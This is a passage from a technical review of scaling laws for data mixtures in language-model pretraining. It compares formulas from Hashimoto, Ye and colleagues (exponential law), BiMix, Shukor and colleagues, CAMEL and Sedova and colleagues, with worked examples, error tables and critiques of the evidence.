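Hashimoto needed only a few training runs to fit the law. Its predictions well beyond those runs had an r² of about 0.9 on two standard supervised learning tasks and about 0.83 on machine translation and question answering, where many simpler methods did worse than random guessing. *The Data Addition Dilemma* (Shen, Raji and Chen, 2024) gives categories of Amazon reviews as an example of the data sources.

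If the number of tokens and the mixture separate in this way, the best mixture is the same for small and large runs. If the loss is instead a sum of single-domain laws with different exponents, the best mixture changes with the amount of data. Suppose two equally important domains have excess losses of (hx)^−0.32 and ((1−h)x)^−0.11, where h is the share of the faster-improving domain and x is the amount of data relative to a first run. The average excess loss is lowest at h = 0.74 when x = 1, but at h = 0.36 when x = 10,000, because by then most of the remaining loss is on the slower-improving domain. With exponents of 0.45 and 0.41, a gap typical of text corpora, the best share only moves from 0.52 to 0.46. Assuming a single exponent is therefore tolerable for mixtures of text, but not for text with images.

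### Letting the mixture change the exponent

Kang and colleagues make both the slope and the level of the learning curve depend on the mixture:

L = −α(h) log D + C(h)

Here L is the logarithm of the loss and α(h) is the scaling exponent for mixture h. They see no closed formula for α(h), so they predict L for each mixture at two small data sizes, D₀ and D₁, and draw a straight line through the two predictions against log D. The slope of that line is their estimate of −α(h), which gives each mixture its own exponent without any extra constants.

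Their predictions at the two small sizes use the optimal transport distance between the training mixture and the validation data, which is the least total movement needed to turn one set of data points into the other. In the simpler version, performance is a linear function of this distance, with a fitted slope and intercept. In a more complex version, the slope and intercept also depend on the mixture proportions.

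Extending a line through two nearby points can magnify errors. Kang and colleagues set D₀ to two thirds of D₁. For a forecast at ten times D₁, the formula multiplies the prediction at D₁ by 6.7 and subtracts 5.7 times the prediction at D₀. An error shared by both predictions carries over to the forecast unchanged, but an error in the prediction at D₀ alone shifts the forecast by 5.7 times as much.

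They compared their method with Hashimoto's on small classification tasks, with three data sources that contained different classes. In one test, they fitted each formula to mixtures in which a chosen source made up less than 55% of the data, then used it to predict accuracy on mixtures where that source made up more. The table gives the average error in percentage points.

| Predictor | CIFAR-10 (photographs) | ImageNet-100 (photographs) | IMDB (film reviews) | MNIST (digits) |
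|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance, with share-dependent constants | 1.3 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 7.3 |
| Distance, two constants | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 4.3 |
| Rational function of the shares | 3.0 | 2.3 | 7.1 | 27.3 |
| Linear function of the shares | 6.0 | 4.6 | 7.5 | 28.0 |

On both sets of photographs, the rational function matched the mixtures used for fitting about as well as the distance methods did, so its larger errors on new mixtures suggest overfitting. It has m² constants for the shares of m sources. With six sources its average error was 1,155 points, and since two accuracies can differ by at most 100 points, the fit had broken down. Kang and colleagues had also adapted the function to predict accuracy, although Hashimoto designed it for loss.

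This test provides no evidence about exponents because the amount of data stayed the same. In a second test, they used 1,000 images per source, some with wrong labels, to forecast accuracy at 2,000 to 10,000 images. The richer version of their method had an average error below 2 points, the lowest of all the methods. But their method differs from Hashimoto's in both the distance and the exponent, so the experiment cannot show which of the two lowered the error.

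More direct evidence comes from language models. *Domain-Aware Scaling Laws Uncover Data Synergy* (2026) fitted Chinchilla laws to models trained on variants of one corpus and evaluated on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. The data exponent was 0.45 with code in the mixture and 0.18 without it, so doubling the data would remove about 27% of the data penalty with code and 12% without it. A poorly estimated floor could account for part of the gap. Removing a target's own domain is also a much larger change than adjusting its share, and adjusting the share hardly changed the caption exponent that Shukor and colleagues measured.

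It is also possible to let exponents differ between targets while keeping them fixed across mixtures. *Representation Matters* (2021) did this for groups within image datasets, with the law

L_g = E_g + S_g/n_g^(p_g) + T_g/n^(q_g)

where n_g is the number of training examples from group g and n is the total. The last term lets a group benefit from everyone else's data. For four classes of CIFAR-10 photographs, T was close to zero for both groups, so almost only a group's own examples mattered. For skin-lesion images, T was close to zero for one group but not for the other. The curves followed the overall trends, but the individual estimates were unstable, because many combinations of constants fitted the data. *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (2025) tried the same law on other data, including medical records, and could not fit it reliably where a group's share had no effect on its loss.

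### An exponential in the shares

Ye, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Laws*, left scale out of the mixing formula altogether. For one model size and one number of tokens, their law for the loss on domain i, first circulated in 2024, is

L_i = c_i + k_i exp(Σ_j t_ij h_j)

The law came from an experiment with two domains, GitHub code and web text. Models with 70 million and 160 million parameters were trained on five mixtures containing 25% to 75% code, with 30 billion tokens per run. After a constant was subtracted from the loss on each domain, the logarithm of the remainder fell linearly as that domain's share rose. A power law in the share was rejected because it predicts infinite loss when the share is zero, whereas real models generalise between domains and have a moderate loss even on a domain they have never seen.

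They then added books as a third domain and trained on 32 mixtures, with shares in steps of one eighth. They fitted four candidate formulas to 24 of the mixtures and tested them on the other 8. The law above had an average error of 0.037 nats on code, 0.007 on books and 0.008 on web text. Another candidate, with a separate exponential term for each training domain, was about as accurate but needed seven constants per target domain instead of five. For comparison, always guessing the middle of the observed range gave errors of 0.88 nats on code, 0.13 on books and 0.10 on web text. The choice of mixture therefore affected the loss far more on code than on books or web text.

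In this law, c_i is the loss that no change of mixture can remove at the given scale, and t_ij describes how training domain j affects the loss on target domain i. Moving ten percentage points from one domain to another multiplies the reducible part of the loss by the same factor whether the receiving domain's share rises from 0% to 10% or from 50% to 60%.

One of the constants is redundant. Because the shares sum to one, adding 1 to every t_ij and dividing k_i by e leaves every prediction unchanged. Only the differences between the t's affect the predictions, so the sign of a single t_ij does not show whether domain j helps or harms domain i.

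Ye and colleagues combine the exponential mixing law with ordinary scaling laws to predict loss at larger scales. For each mixture and each small model, they fit a power law with a floor to the loss during training and extrapolate it to the planned number of steps. For each mixture, they then fit a second power law to these extrapolated losses across model sizes and extrapolate it to the planned size. They fit the mixing law to the resulting full-scale forecasts, one per mixture. They used separate fits because a joint law for size and data was unstable when they tried it.

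Each mixture has its own curves, so the exponents for steps and model size can differ between mixtures. Ye and colleagues still expect the exponents to be insensitive to the data, citing Hashimoto among others, and suggest that a joint law could test this. Several later papers add model size or the number of tokens to the mixing law itself, including one by Shukor and colleagues and *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026).

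The main test used a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens of RedPajama, an open corpus with seven domains, and the target was its average loss on the Pile, another open collection. The Pile isn't labelled by RedPajama's domains, so the formula treated it as a blend of 30 hidden domains whose proportions were estimated in the fit. Models with 70 million parameters were first trained on 40 mixtures. The 20 mixtures that gave the most accurate fit were then used to train models of three larger sizes, up to 410 million parameters.

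The resulting mixture reached the final loss of RedPajama's default mixture after 73% as many steps. Extrapolating the fitted curve for training steps suggests that the default mixture would have needed 48% more steps to match the new mixture's final loss.

The small runs together used about six times as much compute as the 1-billion-parameter run, measured as parameters times tokens. That much compute would be worthwhile only if the developer used the same fits for a much larger model, which Ye and colleagues did not test.

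Their forecasts for the large model were also slightly too low, which they attribute to the laws for steps and size. Blending domains with different exponents would push a forecast with a fitted floor up, so it probably isn't the cause. In separate checks, the law for steps missed by about 0.02 nats when extrapolated from 30,000 to 100,000 steps, and the law for size by 0.003 nats when extrapolated from 305 million to 410 million parameters. Most of the error therefore seems to come from extrapolating the training curves to more steps.

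The two-domain version of the law can also guide continued training. Ye and colleagues took a 70-million-parameter model already trained on the Pile and trained it further on four mixtures of the Pile and Python code. From these runs they predicted the largest share of Python that would leave the loss on the Pile unchanged, and a run at that share confirmed the prediction.

### A power law in the domain's own share

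Ge, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *BIMIX*, kept the power law that Ye and colleagues had rejected. Their law gives the loss on domain i after s training steps as

L_i = (A_i/h_i^(γ_i)) × (B_i/s^(β_i) + C_i)

(They write α for the exponent of the share, which is γ here to distinguish it from the exponent for model size.) They built the formula from two patterns in their training curves. At a fixed number of steps, the loss on a domain plotted against its share was a straight line on log-log axes. At a fixed share, the loss followed a power law in the number of steps, with a floor, and the curves for different shares looked like shifted copies of one another. A shift on logarithmic axes corresponds to multiplication, so they multiplied the two patterns.

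The exponent β_i depends on the target domain but not on the mixture. This is less restrictive than Hashimoto's single exponent and more restrictive than the free exponent of Kang and colleagues.

The multiplication also applies to the floor, so halving a domain's share multiplies its loss by 2^γ however long the model trains. If only the number of tokens from the domain mattered, a smaller share would slow learning but would not raise the loss the model eventually reaches. A permanent penalty is plausible for a small model, since domains compete for limited parameters. A larger model should have less of this competition, but Ge and colleagues fitted the law at one model size.

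BiMix is appealing because it has few constants. Ge and colleagues count 110 for the Pile's 22 domains, compared with 528 for the exponential law at a single number of steps. (In both laws one constant per domain is redundant. In BiMix, this is because A_i only rescales B_i and C_i.) Ge and colleagues suggest that as few as two mixtures could be enough to fit BiMix, but two would determine γ_i exactly and leave no data to check that the loss follows a power law in the share. BiMix's advantage over the exponential law may also be smaller than these counts suggest. Ye and colleagues found that most t's were close to zero, and that the number of mixtures they needed did not grow dramatically between three and seven domains.

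Ge and colleagues trained models of about 280 million parameters on six mixtures of the Pile and six of SlimPajama, a cleaned version of RedPajama, for up to 100 billion tokens. They report two tests of accuracy, both less demanding than they appear from the numbers.

In the first, they fitted the law to all checkpoints except the last and predicted the loss at the last one with a mean relative error below 0.2%. They were extrapolating from 95 billion to 100 billion tokens. By the refitted Chinchilla law, the loss of a model this size would fall by only about 0.15% over that stretch, so predicting no change would have been about as accurate.

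In the other test, they fitted the law to four mixtures and predicted the loss for two new ones. The average R² was 0.97 on the Pile and 0.99 on SlimPajama, with 0.79 for the worst domain. They calculated R² over successive checkpoints of a run, so much of the variance explained is the fall in loss during training, which any reasonable learning curve would capture. An R² across mixtures at one checkpoint would have been a better test of the term for a domain's share.

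### Where the two laws disagree

A made-up example shows how differently the exponential law and BiMix treat small shares. Suppose a model trains on code, with share h, and web text, with share 1 − h. For the loss on code, let the exponential law have c = 1.05, k = 0.56, t = −4.4 for code and t = 0 for web text, so that

L = 1.05 + 0.56 exp(−4.4h)

At a fixed number of steps, BiMix reduces to L = A/h^γ, where L is the loss on a domain, h is the domain's share of the mixture, and A is a coefficient. For example, if A is 1 and γ is 0.15, then L = 1/h^0.15.

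| Share of code | Exponential law | BiMix |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 30% | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| 10% | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 5% | 1.50 | 1.57 |
| 1% | 1.59 | 2.00 |
| 0.1% | 1.61 | 2.82 |
| 0% | 1.61 | infinite |

Between 10% and 50% code, the laws' predicted losses differ by at most about 0.01 nats, which is less than the typical spread between repeated runs. No practical number of experiments in that range would show which law is right. At 1% code the predictions differ by 0.4 nats, and below that they are very different.

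The exponential law and BiMix are both implausible when the share of code is near zero. In a run of 100 billion tokens, a 0.1% share is 100 million tokens of code, yet the exponential law predicts that it would lower the loss by only 0.002 nats compared with no code. BiMix predicts that the model would do worse than random guessing over a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens if fewer than one token in eight million were code. The true curve is probably steep near zero but finite. Hashimoto's rational function can take that shape if web text carries a little of the information that code does.

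The two laws can lead a developer to choose different mixtures. Suppose the loss on web text is 2.4/(1−h)^0.05 under either law, and the developer weights the loss on code at 2% and the loss on web text at 98%. Under the exponential law, the best mixture contains no code, because replacing even a little web text with code raises the weighted loss on web text by more than it lowers the weighted loss on code. Under BiMix, the best share of code is about 4%. The best mixture under BiMix always includes every domain that has any weight in the target, because the loss on an omitted domain would be infinite.

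The published experiments do not settle the matter. Ye and colleagues arrived at the exponential form from a three-domain test that used shares in steps of one eighth, so it covered zero and shares of 12.5% or more, but nothing in between. Ge and colleagues used shares from 0.07% to 73% but never zero, and they warn that their law may not hold under extreme conditions. They tested only six shares of each domain, and for most domains of the Pile the largest was less than ten times the smallest. The widest range was for a set of generated mathematics problems, from 0.07% to 4.3%.

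### Ranking mixtures without a scaling law

A developer who only wants to know which mixture is best doesn't need to predict the loss itself. RegMix, by Liu, Zheng and colleagues, uses small training runs to fit an ordinary regression model that predicts a target from the mixture weights, then picks a mixture with a good predicted score for the large run. It has no exponents. According to Ye and colleagues, it assumes that mixtures keep the same ranking at every scale.

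The simplest regression, L = a + Σ_j w_j h_j, cannot be used to find a balanced mixture. A linear function reaches its minimum at a corner of the allowed range, so the predicted best mixture is always 100% of the domain with the smallest w (barring ties). Finding a balanced optimum requires a regression that allows for curvature or for interactions between the domain proportions. The linear formula also fit poorly in tests by Kang and colleagues, with an average error of 4.4 points on the CIFAR-10 mixtures used to fit it, compared with about 1 point for the rational function and the distance methods.

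Assuming that the ranking of mixtures stays fixed is weaker than assuming a single exponent. If all mixtures share one exponent and one floor, the ranking can't change with the amount of data, but it may also stay the same when the exponents differ slightly. Ye and colleagues tested whether the ranking stays fixed with 20 mixtures of RedPajama. Across models of different sizes, the largest set of mixtures that kept the same order contained 10 of the 20. Across different numbers of training steps for the 70-million-parameter model, it contained 11. That is far more agreement than chance would produce, but too little to rely on when two mixtures score almost the same. Some of the reshuffling may be noise, since mixtures with nearly equal losses can swap places from one run to the next. *AutoScale* (2024) reports that the best weights shift with the amount of data, and it fits a formula for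 the shift to extrapolate the weights.

In practice, the assumption may do little harm for text. Ge and colleagues trained models with about 1 billion parameters on the Pile, using mixtures chosen by RegMix or BiMix, and both methods led to about the same performance on question-answering tasks.

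## How can model size, data and proportions go into one formula?

Shukor and colleagues fitted a single formula for training steps, model size and mixture weights to all of their runs at once, whereas Ye and colleagues combined separate laws for each. Two formulas from 2026 extend the single-formula approach, one to mixture-of-experts models and one to a domain that has too little text. The formulas differ mainly in which constants the mixture weights can change, which determines whether the best mixture for a small model is also the best for a large one.

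### Where the weights enter

Shukor and colleagues start from a Chinchilla law whose five constants may all depend on the weights h, and then restrict that dependence. Their additive law lets the weights change only the floor:

L = E + 1/(Σ_i C_i h_i^(γ_i)) + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss on one target domain, so a developer with several targets fits a separate law for each. C_i sets how much training domain i helps the target, and γ_i sets how quickly that help levels off as the domain's share grows. The law has 5 + 2k constants for k training domains, or 19 for seven.

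The term for the weights has a shape near zero that neither the exponential law nor BiMix has. If γ_i is below 1, the first tokens from a domain lower the loss steeply, but a model that never sees the domain still has a finite loss as long as other domains help.

The additive law puts the mixture weights h in one term and N and D in others, so the best mixture is the same for every N and D. This also holds for several targets, since the sum of their laws is still a function of h plus a function of N and D. Chen and colleagues describe the mixture in this law as shifting the floor without changing the rate of improvement.

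The additive law makes a strong assumption, that the gap in loss between two data mixtures stays constant as the number of training tokens grows. Suppose that after 10 billion tokens, a model trained on 10% code has a loss on code 0.30 nats higher than a model trained on 50% code. Under the additive law, the gap is still 0.30 nats after a trillion tokens. If only the number of code tokens mattered, and β were 0.45, the gap would have shrunk to 0.04 nats.

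There is also a theoretical reason to expect the gap to shrink. When the target is one of the training domains, the true floor can depend only slightly on the weights. An ideal predictor of the whole mixture gives any document from domain i at least h_i times the probability that an ideal predictor of that domain alone would give it. Its total loss on the document is therefore higher by at most ln(1/h_i). For a domain with a 10% share, that is 2.3 nats, or about 0.002 nats per token in a 1,000-token document. A fitted floor that changes much more than this with the weights must include effects of limited model size and data, which should fade as scale grows.

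The joint law keeps the same floor and lets the two coefficients depend on the weights as well:

A^h = (Σ_i C_i^A h_i)^(γ^A) and B^h = (Σ_i C_i^B h_i)^(γ^B)

The joint law has 5 + 4k constants for k domains, or 33 for seven domains. If every C_i^A equals A, every C_i^B equals B and both powers are 1, the sums reduce to A and B because the shares add up to one, which gives the additive law. A properly fitted joint law therefore never has a larger error than the additive law on the runs used for fitting.

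The data term has a simple reading when γ^B equals −β. It becomes

1/(Σ_i C_i^B h_i D)^β

Here h_i D is the number of tokens from domain i, and each counts as C_i^B useful tokens for the target. If only the target's own tokens count, the data term becomes that of a single-domain law. The joint law can therefore describe a gap that closes with scale. The best mixture now depends on N and D. This dependence weakens as both grow, because the two penalties shrink and the floor term dominates.

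Both laws keep α and β fixed for a given target. A third version, the full law, makes these exponents depend on the weights too, using expressions of the same form as those for the coefficients. The formula as printed adds 2k constants (Shukor and colleagues count 2k + 1), for a total of 47 with seven domains.

### From 1.4 billion parameters to 3 billion

For text, Shukor and colleagues trained models of four sizes, from 412 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on the seven domains of SlimPajama. They trained the smallest models on 60 mixtures and the largest on 20, with between 4 and 46 billion tokens per run. They then predicted the losses of a 3-billion-parameter model trained on four mixtures with up to 100 billion tokens.

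The table gives the mean relative errors on the 3-billion-parameter model, in percent.

| Target domain | Additive law | Joint law | Full law |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv papers | 2.09 | 1.62 | 1.83 |
| Books | 0.80 | 1.19 | 1.14 |
| C4 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.41 |
| GitHub code | 1.17 | 2.51 | 1.97 |
| Common Crawl | 0.58 | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| Stack Exchange | 0.36 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| Wikipedia | 4.45 | 2.09 | 1.98 |
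| Average | 1.39 | 1.30 | 1.21 |
| Average without Wikipedia | 0.89 | 1.17 | 1.09 |

If the excess loss is about 15% of the loss, as in the Chinchilla example, the additive law's error is about 2% of the excess on C4 and about 30% on Wikipedia. The C4 forecast is very good, but the Wikipedia forecast is not much use for choosing between mixtures.

On average the joint law is slightly better than the additive law, but it is worse on five of the seven domains. Its advantage comes from Wikipedia and arXiv, and without Wikipedia the additive law has the lowest average error of the three laws. The joint law fitted the small runs more closely on every domain, so some of its 14 extra constants probably captured quirks of those runs.

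The test also extrapolates a fairly short way beyond the fit. The largest test run used less than five times the compute of the largest run in the fit, with about twice the parameters and twice the tokens. Over a doubling of tokens, it is hard to tell whether a mixture effect stays constant or slowly fades.

The multimodal runs extrapolated further, using laws fitted to models with 106 to 932 million parameters to predict losses at 2.3 and 8 billion. The models were trained on plain text, captioned images and documents with interleaved pictures. At 8 billion parameters, which took up to 14 times the compute of the largest fitted run, the additive law's average error was about 0.8% and the joint law's about 0.6%. The joint law was more accurate on all three domains at that size, which is the study's best evidence that the coefficients depend on the weights.

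For vision, the team trained image encoders on four collections of captioned images and tested the laws on a model with 1.1 billion parameters. The errors were larger, averaging 2.6% for the additive law and 2.2% for the joint law. Most of the error came from the collection with machine-written captions, where both laws were off by about 6%.

Shukor and colleagues also compared their additive law with earlier mixing laws at a fixed model size of 200 million parameters. They fitted each law to 25 mixtures of four domains from the Pile and tested it on the other 59. The additive law's predictions of the loss on GitHub code were off by 0.26% and BiMix's by 2.26%, and BiMix was worse on the other three domains too. BiMix takes only the target domain's own share as input, so its prediction for code is the same whether the rest of the mixture is web text or Stack Exchange. The additive law can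 distinguish the two, but it has 11 constants per target to BiMix's 5. It also always fitted better than the four formulas that Ye and colleagues had considered, and usually predicted new mixtures better.

A developer can fit these laws with fairly few mixtures. The errors stopped falling after about 10 mixtures for three or four domains and about 20 for six or eight, although the team tested six and eight domains at only one model size. With very few mixtures, the additive law was slightly more accurate than the joint law.

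### Do the exponents depend on the mixture?

Shukor and colleagues write that letting the exponents depend on the weights "never yielded any significant improvement", but later in the paper they call the improvement for vision sizeable. In their table of average errors, the full law is slightly more accurate than the joint law for text (1.21% against 1.30%) and vision (2.04% against 2.21%), and slightly less accurate for the multimodal models (0.60% against 0.58%).

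The results for individual domains weaken the case for variable exponents on text. The full law had a lower error than the joint law on five of the seven domains, but GitHub code accounts for about 85% of the net gain. On GitHub, the additive law, which has the fewest constants, had a lower error than either, so variable exponents recovered only part of the accuracy lost by letting the coefficients vary. On the small runs used for fitting, the full law's error was at most 0.02 percentage points below the joint law's on any text domain, so there was almost no reason in those runs to let the exponents vary for text.

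The differences are also much smaller than the noise in training. At a loss of 2 nats, the gap between 1.30% and 1.21% is about 0.002 nats, less than a tenth of the spread Bryant and Liu measured between repeated runs. The text averages come from only four mixtures at one model size.

On the multimodal models with 8 billion parameters, the full law had a higher error than the joint law on captioned images (1.33% against 1.17%) and about the same error on the other two domains. It was also worse on average in a separate extrapolation on four domains of the Pile. It did best on the vision runs, where it beat the joint law on all four domains. Even so, an average error of 2% on a model about twice the size of the largest one in the fit suggests that something other than the exponents is missing.

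These tests could easily have missed a real dependence of moderate size. If one mixture's β were 0.05 larger than another's, going from 46 to 100 billion tokens would shrink its data penalty by an extra 4%, which is less than 0.01 nats if the penalty is around 0.2. The range of mixtures was also limited. Shukor and colleagues report a minimum weight of 0.1 per domain, which confines each of the seven weights to between 10% and 40%. By contrast, the large change in β that *Domain-Aware Scaling Laws Uncover Data Synergy* reported came from removing code from the mixture altogether.

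The full law doesn't address whether exponents differ between domains. Each target has its own fitted law under all three formulas, so α and β can differ between Wikipedia and code. The additive and joint laws only require that the loss on Wikipedia falls with the same exponents whatever the model trained on. If a developer adds the seven laws together to get an overall loss, the sum has seven pairs of exponents, and its effective exponents change with scale if those pairs differ.

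I think the text results are weak evidence that exponents hardly depend on the mixture weights when every domain has a substantial share, and no evidence about mixtures that leave a domain out.

### Learning rates and the 7-billion-parameter models

Most of these experiments used a constant learning rate, which sets how far each training step adjusts the parameters. Each checkpoint could therefore stand for a finished run of that length, so the study needed fewer training runs. Developers of competitive models usually lower the rate to near zero by the end of training, often along a cosine curve. A checkpoint from the middle of such a run is not equivalent to a finished shorter run, so each amount of data needs its own run.

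Shukor and colleagues repeated the experiment with a cosine learning-rate schedule on four domains of the Pile. They trained models of 90 to 700 million parameters with 25 mixtures and five amounts of data, refitted the laws, and predicted the loss at 1.3 billion parameters. The average error was 0.76% for the additive law and 0.54% for the joint law. Under the additive law, the best domain weights were 35%, 18%, 30% and 17%, compared with 34%, 17%, 32% and 17% at a constant learning rate.

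The formula therefore works under either learning-rate schedule, and the best mixture barely changes. However, the check does not show that a law fitted at a constant learning rate predicts the loss of a run with a decaying one. The 7-billion-parameter text models used a cosine schedule, so they tested only the choice of mixture.

The team trained four of these models on 150 billion tokens each. The first used SlimPajama's own proportions, and the second used equal shares. The third used the mixture that minimises the average loss over the seven domains, according to the additive law. For the fourth, the team fitted a law to the loss on OpenHermes, a small high-quality dataset for aligning models that was not in the training mixture, and chose the mixture with the lowest predicted loss. CORE is the median score over a set of standard benchmarks, MMLU is a multiple-choice exam across many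 subjects, and BoolQ consists of yes-or-no questions.

| Mixture | Common Crawl | Stack Exchange | Wikipedia | CORE | MMLU | BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SlimPajama's proportions | 52.2% | 3.3% | 3.8% | 52 | 25 | 51 |
| Equal shares | 14.3% | 14.3% | 14.3% | 53 | 30 | 46 |
| Lowest average loss | 12.1% | 17.9% | 17.0% | 56 | 32 | 60 |
| Lowest loss on OpenHermes | 36.9% | 13.5% | 1.0% | 58 | 37 | 67 |

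The mixture aimed at OpenHermes did best on all three scores. MMLU questions have four options, so guessing would score 25, and the default mixture taught the model nothing the test could detect. On other benchmarks the mixture made little difference. All four models scored 65 on WinoGrande, a test of what pronouns refer to, and the default mixture did best on the harder of two sets of school science questions. With only one model per mixture, the smaller gaps may be noise.

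The additive law recommended no Wikipedia text for OpenHermes, and the team raised the share to 1% by hand. If the 10% minimum weight applied to the SlimPajama runs, this recommendation is well outside the mixtures used for the fit, as are the shares for books (4.8%) and code (6.6%). The model's good results are encouraging, but they don't show that zero was the right share for Wikipedia.

In the multimodal runs, mixtures chosen with the additive and joint laws performed about equally well, and both beat equal shares and mixtures from earlier work. The joint law predicts that interleaved documents become less important as the number of tokens grows, and that larger models need more plain text. The additive law gives a single mixture, which was close enough to the average of the joint law's mixtures that Shukor and colleagues recommend it as the practical choice.

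When the target is a single training domain, the best training mix under the fitted law is usually that domain alone. When the target combined several domains, the best training weights differed from the target weights in every case the team examined. Under these fits, a developer who wants a model for equal parts code and encyclopedia text would do better to train on an unequal mix of the two.

### Dividing a model's parameters between domains

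*Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization*, first circulated in March 2026, derives the effect of the mixture weights by assuming that a model divides its N parameters among several hidden domains, each a blend of the labelled sources. If source j makes up a share h_j of the training data and a fraction t_ij of that source belongs to hidden domain i, then domain i has weight u_i = Σ_j t_ij h_j.

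Hidden domain i has a loss of C_i + A_i/n_i^(a_i) when n_i parameters are devoted to it. The theory assumes that training finds the division that minimises the total, Σ u_i A_i/n_i^(a_i), subject to the n_i adding up to N. At the minimum, moving a parameter from one domain to another can't lower the total, so a_i A_i u_i/n_i^(a_i+1) is the same for every domain. If all the exponents equal a, each n_i is a fixed fraction of N, proportional to (A_i u_i)^(1/(a+1)).

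Substituting this into the loss gives a penalty on each domain that falls as u_i^(−a/(a+1)) and as N^(−a), provided that the weights stay close to some reference mixture. The published law, called CAMEL, then gives each hidden domain its own exponents:

L = C + Σ_i K_i/(u_i^(p_i) N^(a_i)), with p_i = a_i/(a_i + 1)

For a = 0.35, p is 0.26. Doubling the weight of a small domain would then raise its parameters by about two thirds and cut its penalty by 16%. Doubling the size of the whole model would cut the penalty by 22%.

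CAMEL includes a separate model-size exponent for each domain in one formula, which makes it the closest of these laws to a plain sum of power laws. But its derivation requires the exponents to be nearly equal, and the terms that the proof drops are about three quarters as large as the differences in exponent that the law keeps. The separate exponents are therefore better seen as a reasonable fitting choice than as a result of the theory.

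The differences between the exponents also make the law useful. If all the a_i were equal, N^(−a) would factor out of the sum, and the best mixture for any one target would be the same at every size. Domains with larger exponents fade from the total only slowly, though this fading is the justification offered for near-equality. In the earlier example with exponents of 0.32 and 0.11, the domain with the 0.32 exponent still made up 13% of the excess loss after a 10,000-fold increase in data.

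The experiment that motivates the theory also suggests that the exponents are unequal. The team trained a small, a medium and a large model on a mixture of mathematics and general knowledge. The drop in loss from small to large was about 2.4 times the drop from small to medium for mathematics, and about 4.3 times for knowledge. They concluded that each domain's share of the parameters changes with model size. But if the exponents were equal, their own derivation would give each domain a fixed share, and the two ratios would be the same. Within this theory, the result requires a smaller exponent for knowledge than for mathematics.

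CAMEL contains no term for the number of training tokens. In the experiments, each model first trained to its compute-optimal number of tokens, and the mixtures varied only during a final stage of 20 billion tokens. The law therefore describes how to mix data at the end of training, when developers add high-quality material. It would need another term to predict losses for a whole run.

The models were mixtures of experts. The largest one in the fit had 7 billion parameters, with 150 million active for any given token, and the target model had 55 billion, with 1.2 billion active. Models of six sizes were each trained on 11 mixtures of English, Chinese, code, mathematics and knowledge, for 66 runs in total. One mixture was the reference, and the other ten each raised or lowered one source by 20%. The law has 36 constants if it uses five hidden domains, the number that gave the lowest error,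 and both exponents of each domain are free. That is a lot to fit from 66 runs with such similar mixtures.

The team wanted to maximise benchmark scores, so they fitted an S-shaped curve that turns losses on many validation sets into accuracy on a benchmark. An accurate fit needed more than 200 validation sets, but the team had only 80 checkpoints to fit each curve, so each curve had more coefficients than data points. The curves predicted accuracy closely for 20 further checkpoints, though these came from the same collection of runs.

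On the 55-billion-parameter model, the mixture chosen with CAMEL scored a weighted average of 53.2% on seven benchmarks, compared with 52.6% for a mixture chosen with the laws of Shukor and colleagues and 49.6% for the best recipe from a direct search on the target model. The comparison with Shukor and colleagues' laws is slightly tilted toward CAMEL, because the two were fitted on different sets of runs. CAMEL's fit used an "hourglass" design, with most runs at the smallest and largest sizes, while the competing laws used an even spread. The team's own tests had found the hourglass to be the most accurate design for a fixed budget.

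As models grew, the recommended share of knowledge data rose and the shares of mathematics and code fell. The team interprets this as larger models absorbing knowledge more efficiently. The formula allows a different explanation, that the loss on knowledge falls more slowly with model size, so knowledge makes up more of what remains to be learned. That would agree with the ratios of 2.4 and 4.3, and with the slightly higher model-size exponents that Brandfonbrener and colleagues found for code and mathematics. The benchmark curves may also cause part of the shift, since their slopes change as the losses fall.

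### A target domain that runs out

Shukor and colleagues' scaling laws assume an unlimited supply of fresh text from every domain, a limitation they acknowledge. Their own 7-billion-parameter runs were already close to breaking this assumption. SlimPajama has 627 billion tokens, about 21 billion of them from Stack Exchange. A 150-billion-token run with 17.9% Stack Exchange text uses about 27 billion tokens of it, so the model would have seen that text about 1.3 times.

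Sedova, Seto and colleagues at Apple (2026) studied what happens well beyond that point in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*. They trained over 2,000 models with 101 to 805 million parameters on mixtures of a scarce target source and a plentiful generic one. The scarce sources included German, French and Swahili text, mathematical web pages and the highest-rated parts of a web collection. If the target source has D_t unique tokens and makes up a share h of a run of D tokens, the model sees it r = hD/D_t times.

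For a fixed share, the loss on the target first fell and then rose as the model began to memorise the repeated text. The point at which it began to rise depended mainly on r, not on the share, so a share of 20% could be harmless with a billion unique tokens and damaging with 50 million. The best number of repetitions grew with the length of the run and reached 15 to 20. For 50 million German tokens, the best share was 9.5% for the smallest model and 1.9% for a model with 539 million parameters. Each model trained on about 100 tokens per parameter, so both shares amount to roughly 20 passes.

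Sedova and colleagues contrast this with a common rule of thumb, from work on training with a single source, that text loses its value after about four passes. The contrast is weaker than it looks, because by their own summary that earlier work found that repeated text was nearly as good as new text for up to four passes and that worthwhile gains continued to about 16. The figure of 15 to 20 is also the point of lowest loss, not the point where repeated tokens start to lose value. Their explanation for the high tolerance, that the generic source keeps supplying new text and so limits memorisation, is still plausible.

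Larger models overfitted sooner but still reached lower losses. Defining the scarce source more broadly could also help. After 30 billion tokens, the loss on the target was 2.80 for a model that used the top 1% of web pages by quality and 2.33 for one that used the next 9%, a much bigger set.

The law replaces the number of tokens with an effective number. The target's tokens count as

D_T = D_t [1 + r₁(1 − e^(−(r−1)/r₁))]

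where r₁ is a fitted constant that sets how fast repeated text loses value. If r₁ = 10, the second pass is worth 95% of the first, passes 11 to 20 together are worth 2.6 first passes, and no amount of repetition makes the source worth more than 11. The effective total adds the generic tokens, with each target token counting as τ generic ones:

D_eff = (1 − h)D + τD_T

The loss on the target is then

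L = E + A/N^α + B N^δ/D_eff^β + γh

Sedova and colleagues use α and β the other way round. The factor N^δ makes the data penalty larger for bigger models, which overfit faster, and γh is a penalty for giving the target a large share. The law has nine constants, or six at a fixed model size. Without the repetition term, D_eff is the count of useful tokens that appears in the joint law when γ^B = −β, so this law in effect extends the joint law's data term to a source that runs out.

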